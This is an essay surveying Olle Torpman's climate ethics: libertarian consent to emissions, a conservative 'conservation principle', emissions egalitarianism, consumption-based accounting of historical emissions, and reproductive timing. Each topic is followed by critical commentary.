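Ordinary libertarianism condemns only actual infringements, so it has trouble dealing with risk. David Friedman, a libertarian economist, imagines someone playing Russian roulette with the gun pointed at another person's head, and asks what happens if the revolver has a million chambers. Friedman thinks libertarianism would forbid every risky act. Torpman disagrees, because a merely probable infringement is not an infringement. On his account, imposing a risk on people is wrong in itself only if they have not consented to it and it frightens them or limits what they can do. The Deepwater Horizon oil rig, which exploded in 2010 and killed eleven people, apparently had not frightened or restricted anyone before the explosion.

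Risk can still matter indirectly. If an act crosses someone's boundary in a way too small to bother them, they may still refuse consent because of the risk it also carries. On Torpman's account, emissions always cross boundaries, so people may object to emissions because of the floods and storms they might help cause.

In the chapter on self-defence, Torpman finds no libertarian basis for requiring that defence be proportionate to the attack. He thinks it plausible that people should use no more force than they need, but he isn't sure libertarianism can justify this rule either. The only firm limit protects innocent bystanders. A person may build a sea wall, for example, but may not use fans to blow other people's emissions onto a neighbour.

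Torpman accepts that without a rule of proportionality, people may even kill to stop very minor aggressions. Combined with the argument about emissions, this apparently allows a poor farmer to shoot a tourist on the way to the airport. Few libertarians would accept that, so they have a reason to adopt Mack's exception for minor intrusions, which would also undo much of the case against emissions.

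Libertarianism recognises only individuals as moral agents, but Torpman argues that it can still condemn taking part in a collective wrong. It does so if a person agrees to share responsibility, contributes causally to the outcome or personally authorises what the group does. People can therefore act wrongly by taking part even if their own emissions make no difference to the climate.

Under libertarianism, governments may stop people from violating rights and may redistribute wealth to repair past violations. Torpman says these measures would not aim directly at limiting climate change but would probably have that effect. According to a chapter published by E-International Relations, a carbon-neutral economy needs enormous public investment and subsidies, which libertarianism seems unable to justify. Citing Torpman, the chapter nevertheless lists the view that excessive emissions violate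 rights as one of two potential libertarian arguments for climate action.

Torpman concludes that libertarianism recommends lower emissions and less extraction of resources such as forests and fossil fuels. He is less sure that this supports the theory. The conclusion fits the common intuition that climate change is a serious moral problem, but he doubts that libertarianism explains this intuition better than its rivals do. He has good reason to doubt it. On the libertarian account, a flight is wrong because its gases reach people who have not consented, and droughts and floods matter mainly as reasons to withhold consent. Most people would surely say the flight is wrong because of the droughts and floods themselves.

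In a second article from 2021, "Mid-Libertarianism and the Utilitarian Proviso", Torpman addresses other gaps in libertarianism. According to the abstract on PhilPeople, libertarianism explains why stealing and enslaving are wrong, but because it focuses only on rights against interference, it cannot explain some other intuitions, including one about what the utterly rich should do. The title indicates that his remedy is a proviso with utilitarian content. According to the thesis, an unconditional duty to help others conflicts with self-ownership, but left-libertarians avoid the conflict by imposing duties only on people who take natural resources. A utilitarian proviso could presumably work the same way.

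### Constructing a conservative ethics

In the Swedish article *En konservativ etik?* ("A conservative ethics?", 2025), Torpman tries to identify the ethics of conservatism. He assumes that a moral theory must specify what is valuable, how people should treat what is valuable, and for whose sake. He considers only conservatism that treats its values as basic, not the kind that defends tradition as a means to freedom or welfare.

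Torpman holds that conservatives value the well-established, naturalness, traditions, the good life, stability, community, continuity and order for their own sake. Torbjörn Tännsjö, one of his thesis supervisors, has argued that conservatism has no final values (things valuable in themselves) and perhaps not even political goals. Torpman replies that conservatives in different societies can defend different customs and still share deeper values, which take different forms in different places. He also cites Anthony Quinton and Anne Norton, who say that conservatives have many political goals, including security and prosperity.

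The reply shows that shared values are possible, and Quinton and Norton's list is some evidence that they exist. But the first item on Torpman's list supports much of Tännsjö's position, because if conservatives value the well-established for its own sake, what they defend depends largely on what is established where they live. Torpman also cites the same 2022 encyclopedia entry by Tännsjö for the view that the well-established is conservatism's one basic value, so the two philosophers may be closer than the article suggests.

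Torpman proposes treating these values according to the conservation principle (*bevarandeprincipen*), under which an act is right if and only if it preserves what is valuable. The principle has a negative side, which forbids threatening what is valuable, and a positive side, which requires people to protect it actively. The negative side takes precedence, so nobody may destroy something valuable to save something else. Torpman also considers basing conservatism on a virtue of stewardship instead, but he thinks the principle can explain why virtues matter, along with other things.

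Torpman finds that conservative ethics centres moral status on human beings, although a version that values nature for its own sake is possible. Nature still gets considerable protection, because much of what conservatives value as natural, old or part of their history is not human. Conservatives' responsibility may stop at the national border or extend to other countries. Torpman's final formula combines these answers by holding that an act is permissible if and only if it preserves the traditions, lives, social orders, stability and nature found in one's own nation or in other nations with similar values.

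Taken literally, this requirement forbids reading a novel, because doing so preserves none of these things. Requiring only that people not threaten them would avoid the problem. Which nations the principle covers matters even more for climate policy. A conservative who owes nothing to foreigners has no direct reason to care about droughts abroad, and the article leaves open which version conservatives should prefer.

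The principle is hard to apply. Suppose, to take an example that is not Torpman's, that a company wants to build a wind farm among centuries-old pastures and stone walls. If the turbines would ruin a valuable landscape, the negative side of the principle forbids them, even if they would help save other landscapes from warming. But Torpman also says conservatives can accept large changes that are needed to fight more serious ones, and unchecked warming would change the pastures more than turbines would.

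Conservatives could reconcile the two rules by saying that the turbines alter the landscape without destroying it, since a later generation can take them down, and the article favours gradual and reversible change. They could also apply the negative side to the coal or gas that the wind farm would replace, because burning it threatens valuable things too. Both options would then break the rule, and conservatives would have to decide which loss is worse. Torpman quotes Quinton and Norton's view that no conservative value overrides all the others, so his theory gives them little help. A single wind farm also makes almost no difference to the climate, so it is hard to show that this one is needed.

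Torpman returned to the subject in Filosofisk tidskrift (2026), in a review of *Konservatismer*, an anthology by Swedish writers with ties to conservatism. Several of them deny that conservatism has fixed principles, and one calls it the opposite of an ideology. Torpman disagrees, and finds a common ethics in their own remarks about stewardship, caution, loyalty and inherited institutions. He considers the book useful as a reference work but philosophically rather thin.

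In his summary in the review, political measures are justifiable only if they help to preserve the traditions, orders, ways of life and institutions established in the community. Unlike the 2025 formula, this summary leaves out nature. He offers it only as a rough statement and refers readers to the earlier article, but the omission matters for climate policy because a community's established way of life can depend on oil.

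### The conservatism project and its policy advice

Torpman's Formas-funded project on conservatism and climate change runs until 2028. The other members are Brandstedt, Ramöller, Duus-Otterström and the psychologist Kirsti Jylhä. According to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Conservative climate justice for a sustainable transformation*, the group is studying what the ethical principles of conservatism are and what climate policies follow from them. It is also studying how people of different ideologies see these principles and policies, and how conservatism works as an ideology and an identity in resistance to climate action.

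The project held its first international workshop on 2 and 3 April 2025. Torpman and Ramöller, who organised it, invited scholars from several fields to discuss which values and principles are central to conservatism, and planned to use the findings to develop climate policies, according to the Institute for Futures Studies' *Contemporary perspectives on conservatism*. The project's page lists no results. Torpman's 2025 article answers the first of the four questions, though it does not mention the project. The psychological questions may matter most in practice. If conservatives oppose climate policy mainly because they associate it with the left, showing that it follows from their principles may not change many minds.

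Torpman recognises this problem in an undated interview, the Institute for Futures Studies' *Climate policies for conservatives*. He says that conservatives and liberals naturally oppose proposals from the left partly because of identity, but also because these proposals ignore their values. Climate measures have often required quick results and changes to how people eat and travel, and have moved decisions to the European Union. His advice is therefore partly for the left. He thinks socialist and green parties would win wider support if they designed proposals that did not conflict with conservative and liberal values. For conservatives, he recommends cautious measures that protect traditions, communities and national self-determination, though he warns that these values can conflict.

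The Institute for Futures Studies makes more detailed proposals in its policy brief *Verktygslådan för en liberal-konservativ klimatomställning* ("The toolkit for a liberal-conservative climate transition"). The brief names no author, so it is safest to attribute it to the Institute. Torpman may well have written it, since he is the listed contact and its only reference is his 2025 report for the think tank Timbro, *En grön höger?* ("A green right?").

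The brief recommends a broad tax on greenhouse gases, including methane and nitrous oxide, and using the revenue to lower taxes on work. It also proposes phasing out fossil fuels by fixed dates, compensating the people and municipalities affected, encouraging local ownership of shared resources, and investing in measures that both cut emissions and prepare communities for a warmer climate.

The proposed tax fits poorly with Torpman's thesis, in which he argued that paying compensation does not make it permissible to cross someone's boundary without consent. Under the tax, people may keep emitting if they pay, and most of the money goes to taxpayers at home rather than to the people the emissions affect. The Institute for Futures Studies can defend this because its brief starts from a looser liberalism, on which emissions violate rights when they harm people's lives, health or property, and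 the state may respond with taxes. A strict libertarian who accepted the thesis's argument would have to reject the tax as too lenient.

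## Emission shares, past emissions and having children

The equal per capita view, also called emissions egalitarianism, is that everyone should get an equal share of the emissions the climate can bear. Its supporters include John Broome and the utilitarian philosopher Peter Singer. Torpman has defended it in two papers and written the chapter "What is Emissions Egalitarianism?" for a book on climate justice from E-International Relations.

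The shares are permits to emit. Countries would agree on a global total, divide it, and then use or sell their permits, so equal permits need not lead to equal emissions. The two main alternatives to equal shares are grandfathering, which gives more permits to people whose lives and investments already depend on high emissions, and the subsistence view, which gives more to people with greater needs.

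### The case for equal shares

Several critics have argued that no general moral theory supports equal shares. Torpman replies to them in his first paper on the subject, "The Case for Emissions Egalitarianism" (2019). One of his arguments is the utilitarian one that an equal division tends to produce more welfare, because an extra tonne of emissions usually does more for someone who emits little than for someone who emits a lot. The legal scholars Eric Posner and David Weisbach object that climate change will hurt some countries much more than others, and that an ideal division would reflect this. Torpman answers that nobody knows enough about who would gain how much from extra permits, and that money is a better way to even out such differences.

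Torpman also uses John Rawls's thought experiment, in which people choose principles without knowing their own place in society. Any unequal division leaves someone with fewer permits than an equal one would, so people who want to guard against the worst outcome would choose equality. But they would presumably care about how well off they were overall, not how many permits they held. Torpman replies that equal permits can be part of a wider scheme that makes the worst off as well off as possible. Unequal permits can be too, if other payments make up the difference, so his reply gives no reason to prefer equal ones.

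The libertarian argument builds on Torpman's question in his thesis about how libertarians should distribute emission rights. In 2019 he relied on equal-share left-libertarianism, which limits everyone to an equal share of natural resources. Christian Baatz and Konrad Ott object that nobody can come to own the atmosphere's capacity to absorb gases, because nobody created it through labour or investment. Others suggest that this capacity belongs to no one. Torpman replies that people can acquire things without creating them, and that the equal-share limit also applies to using unowned things.

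The argument for equal shares is hard to reconcile with the thesis's argument about consent, because an equal share would be well above the limit that the world's lowest emitter sets. A left-libertarian who accepts both arguments would have to say that people may hold emission permits they have no right to use unless they offset the emissions.

Some objections are practical. Forests and lakes that absorb carbon lie within particular countries, and both the population and the available emissions change from year to year. Torpman points out that these problems affect every way of dividing permits, and that estimates are good enough for sharing out fish stocks. Rival methods also need figures on everyone's needs or dependence on emissions. Posner and Weisbach prefer a carbon tax, which requires no division. Torpman replies that a country could use such a tax at home to stay within its share,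 but would still need to know what that share was.

### Isolationism

Critics also accuse the view of isolationism, meaning that it treats emission permits separately from poverty, trade, development and other matters of justice. In *Isolationism and the equal per capita view* (2020), Torpman accepts that the view is isolationist but denies that this is a fault.

The philosopher Simon Caney argues that justice concerns people's total package of goods, so emission permits need no separate principle of distribution. Someone with fewer permits could have more of something else, such as clean technology. Torpman replies that nobody can yet meet basic needs without causing emissions. He adds that even if other goods could replace permits, this would not mean poorer people should get more permits, since money can correct inequalities with far less information about each person. This is a reasonable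 defence against Caney, but it gives no positive reason to make permits equal, and Torpman says he has not shown that the equal view is better than its rivals.

Another objection is that poor people need to emit more as their countries develop. Torpman answers with a history-sensitive version of the view, which counts past emissions against future permits. Bangladeshis each emit about half a tonne a year. By his figures, they could each emit another half tonne, plus more because their past emissions were low, and could sell any permits they did not use.

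Posner and Weisbach reply that some poor countries have high emissions per person. Torpman says this is largely because the usual method attributes emissions to producers. He favours consumption-based accounting, which attributes them to consumers of the goods and services, and he claims that developing countries then drop off the list of top emitters. But switching methods can make less difference than his claim suggests. Düvel and García-Portela (2026), in *Fairness in Emissions Accounting*, give China's emissions as 8 tonnes per person by production and 7.2 by consumption.

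Cutting emissions also costs some people more than others. Canadians need more heating, and Yoram Margalioth and Yinon Rudich find it unfair to make them buy permits to stay warm. Torpman replies that Canadians are rich enough to buy permits and can also cut luxuries, switch to cleaner energy or offset their emissions. He leaves it to Canada to protect poor Canadians, so they depend on their government to pass on the costs fairly.

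Dominic Roser and Christian Seidel argue that the equal per capita view leaves out who caused the problem. They imagine a lake that can sustain only 2,000 bathing sessions a year, partly because the owners of nearby mansions have been emptying waste water into it. It seems unfair to give those owners as many sessions as everyone else. Torpman replies that the permits should cover phosphate, not bathing. The mansion owners have then already used part of their share, and deducting more for having caused the problem would count the same pollution twice. Who should pay for the damage is a separate question that the equal per capita view is not meant to settle.

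The last objection is that governments would never agree. Large developing countries want needs taken into account, and rich countries would resist paying hundreds of billions of dollars for permits. Torpman replies that the history-sensitive version helps poor countries, while rich ones can cut emissions at home or transfer clean technology instead of buying permits. He also follows Singer in thinking the view's simplicity makes it a good compromise. But the history-sensitive version is much less simple, because countries would have to agree how far back to count emissions and by what method. Rich countries would also start with fewer permits.

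Like Torpman, McLaughlin (2024) defends equal shares against this charge in *Global egalitarianism and climate change* and rejects the idea that shares should follow from a general egalitarian theory of justice.

### Emissions of the dead

If past emissions count, a young Canadian may get fewer permits because of what other Canadians emitted a century ago. Torpman answers that living people still use much of what the dead produced, such as roads, hospitals and houses. He develops this answer in *Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting and Historical Emissions* (2022), arguing that consumption-based accounting solves the problem of who should take responsibility for historical emissions.

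The paper is about remedial responsibility, which is liability to fix a problem or pay for it, regardless of blame. For Torpman, a solution must explain why the people it holds responsible are the right ones, and those people must be able to do something about the problem. Production-based accounting does not meet the second requirement because the producers are dead. Consumption-based accounting assigns some of the dead producers' emissions to living people, who can pay to limit climate change, help others adapt or compensate the victims.

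Torpman defines historical emissions as those made by people who are now dead, but dates them from 1750 to 1990. Many people who were emitting in the 1980s are still alive, so the dates don't fit the definition. He chose 1990 because the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change published its first report that year, and he thinks emitters could no longer plead ignorance afterward. About half of all emissions since 1750 occurred before 1990.

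Torpman gives the example of an apartment house built in 1850. Building it emitted 2,000 tonnes of greenhouse gases, and the house will last 200 years, so each year of use accounts for 10 tonnes. Divided among 100 residents, that is a tenth of a tonne each per year. Someone who lives there for 30 years becomes responsible for three tonnes emitted long before they were born.

The example also shows how much the method leaves out. Residents of the house's first hundred years, nearly all now dead, account for 1,000 of the 2,000 tonnes. Torpman acknowledges that the method cannot assign such emissions, or those from driving in 1950, to living people. He argues only that it covers more than production-based accounting does.

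One of several objections Torpman considers is that the first buyer of a product takes on all its emissions, leaving none for later users. He answers that consuming means using, not buying, so responsibility builds up over a product's life. If the first owner has offset the emissions, later users inherit none, though the owner can charge for the offset in the resale price.

A defender of production-based accounting could assign past emissions to countries, which outlive their citizens. Torpman rejects this because it makes individuals bear the burden of what other individuals did. He also considers the principle that those who benefited should pay and the principle that those who can afford to should pay. He thinks neither explains why the people who would pay are responsible, or settles how to divide the remaining emissions.

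Another worry is that the method would make poor people pay, such as a single mother who needs a car to take her children to school. Torpman replies that responsibility also depends on whether a person can avoid the emissions, so she would be less responsible than someone with more options. The method could also encourage manufacturers to use dirty methods to make durable goods, since future users would share the responsibility. He says there is reason both to make goods durable and to clean up production.

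A more basic difficulty is that Torpman holds consumers responsible partly on causal grounds, because producers would be unlikely to emit anything without demand, and nobody alive today demanded an apartment in 1850. Düvel and García-Portela report a similar point about inherited benefits, that the present generation neither produced them nor asked for them. The builders may have expected later generations to live in the house, but that is a weak causal link to any particular resident. If that link is set aside, the main connection between residents and the old emissions is that they benefit from the house, and Torpman says that benefiting doesn't explain responsibility.

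The method can also make the wrong choice look better. Suppose all 100 residents move to a new house that takes 1,500 tonnes to build and also lasts 200 years. Each resident's yearly figure falls from 0.1 to 0.075 tonnes, but the atmosphere receives another 1,500 tonnes. Torpman could say that accounting only records responsibility and that other principles should guide what people do. Those principles would then need to treat new emissions differently from old ones.

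The paper drew a sceptical commentary, and Torpman replied in the same issue of *Ethics, Policy & Environment* as the original article. In *Replies to "Can Consumption-Based Emissions Accounting Solve the Problem of Historical Emissions?"* (2022), he says his argument shows that changing the method would contribute to solving the problem. This is a weaker claim than the original abstract's, that the method can solve the problem, and it fits the limits he had already admitted.

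Düvel and García-Portela also favour consumption-based accounting, but for a different reason. They want to assign emissions to those who are morally responsible for them, which requires that people could have known about the effects and avoided the emissions. People in rich countries generally know more about climate change and have more luxuries to give up, and counting by consumption assigns more emissions to them. On this approach nobody is morally responsible for emissions from the 1950s, so they reject Torpman's suggestion that covering more emissions makes a method better. If victims still need help after the responsible emitters have paid, they say, those who can afford it should provide it. This seems simpler than tracing very old emissions through buildings and roads.

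Torpman returned to responsibility in "Transferred Outcome Responsibility and Climate Change", a paper he presented at Stockholm University on 30 January 2024 but does not seem to have published. Roughly, someone has outcome responsibility when the benefits and burdens of an outcome belong to them, even if they did nothing blameworthy. According to the abstract, he argues that people can have it without being able to foresee the outcome, that it comes in degrees, and that it may be transferable. In 2022 he had required foreseeability for remedial responsibility. If outcome responsibility doesn't require foreseeability, early industrialists could have been responsible for warming they knew nothing about, and that responsibility might then be transferred to people alive today.

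### When people have children

The size of an equal share also depends on how many people are alive. In *Reproductive Timing and Climate Change* (2021), Torpman argues that both the number of children people have and the age at which they have them matter for the climate. He imagines two worlds in which everyone lives for 90 years and each couple has two children. Four generations are alive at once in the world where people have children at 22½, but only three in the world where they have them at 30.

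The table adds two figures for illustration, a billion people per generation and five tonnes of emissions per person per year. It also uses Torpman's estimate that nature can absorb about 11 billion tonnes a year.

| | Children at 22½ | Children at 30 |
|---|---|---|
| Population | 4 billion | 3 billion |
| Yearly emissions | 20 billion tonnes | 15 billion tonnes |
| Emissions above 11 billion tonnes | 9 billion tonnes | 4 billion tonnes |
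| Equal share of 11 billion tonnes | 2.75 tonnes | 3.67 tonnes |

An obvious objection is that peak warming depends on total emissions, not the yearly rate. Each generation emits 450 billion tonnes over its lifetime in both worlds, so later births only spread these emissions over a longer period. Torpman replies that if humanity lasts for a finite time, fewer people will live in the second world. This is correct if humanity ends at the same time in both worlds. Over 900 years, for instance, the second world would have about 30 new generations instead of 40.

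Torpman also replies that slower emissions give nature more time to absorb them. This is much less convincing for carbon dioxide, because estimates of the warming caused by a given total already include natural absorption and barely change with the speed of emission. Forests and oceans absorb as much as they do because the concentration in the air has been rising, and they would gradually absorb less if it stopped rising. The 11 billion tonnes are therefore not a permanent yearly allowance, which is also a problem for dividing them into equal yearly permits. His reply works better for methane, which breaks down in about a decade, so its warming effect depends more on the yearly rate.

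Torpman adds that later births give people more time to develop cleaner technology. This seems a better argument, because a child born later would then spend more of their life in a cleaner economy. But he also notes that if societies become climate neutral, children will add almost nothing to emissions whenever they are born.

He also suggests that having more children later may be better for the climate than having fewer earlier. This can be true for a while, but if couples in the second world begin to have an average of 2.2 children, each generation will be a tenth larger than the last. The population will pass four billion ninety years after the first larger generation is born, and it will keep growing.

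Torpman concludes that individuals have climate-related reasons to have children as late as possible, other things being equal. He sets aside biological limits, gender equality and the effects on parents and children, so his conclusion isn't advice to wait. The argument fits poorly with equal permits. If each child has their own permit, the child's emissions don't obviously count against the parents' share, although each additional person makes everyone's share slightly smaller.

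The bioethicist Pennings (2026), in *Delayed reproduction*, also welcomes later parenthood, but because people who wait tend to have fewer children. Delay is most common in rich countries, where each person emits more, and mainly affects whether people have a second or later child. In practice, having fewer children may matter more than the effect Torpman isolates by keeping the number of children fixed.

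Torpman's paper is applied climate ethics and contains very little theoretical population ethics. A population ethicist would ask whether a world with four billion people is better or worse than one with three billion, given how well they live. Torpman mentions that the larger population could be better if people flourish despite climate change, or worse if they suffer, but he does not pursue the question.

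*The ethics of population policies* (2021), a review article by Torpman, Eric Brandstedt and the philosopher Henrik Andersson, is mainly about whether governments' population policies can be ethically justified, according to its abstract on PhilPeople. Few analytical philosophers had addressed this directly, so the three also draw on arguments from other discussions. This too is mainly applied ethics, although judging a policy that changes who will exist can require a view on the theoretical questions.

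One chapter of Torpman's thesis asks what libertarianism implies about historical emissions, reproduction and future generations. Future people are a difficult case for a theory based on consent, because someone born in 2100 cannot agree today to emissions that will still be in the air then. Most of the people who produced those emissions will be dead by that time.
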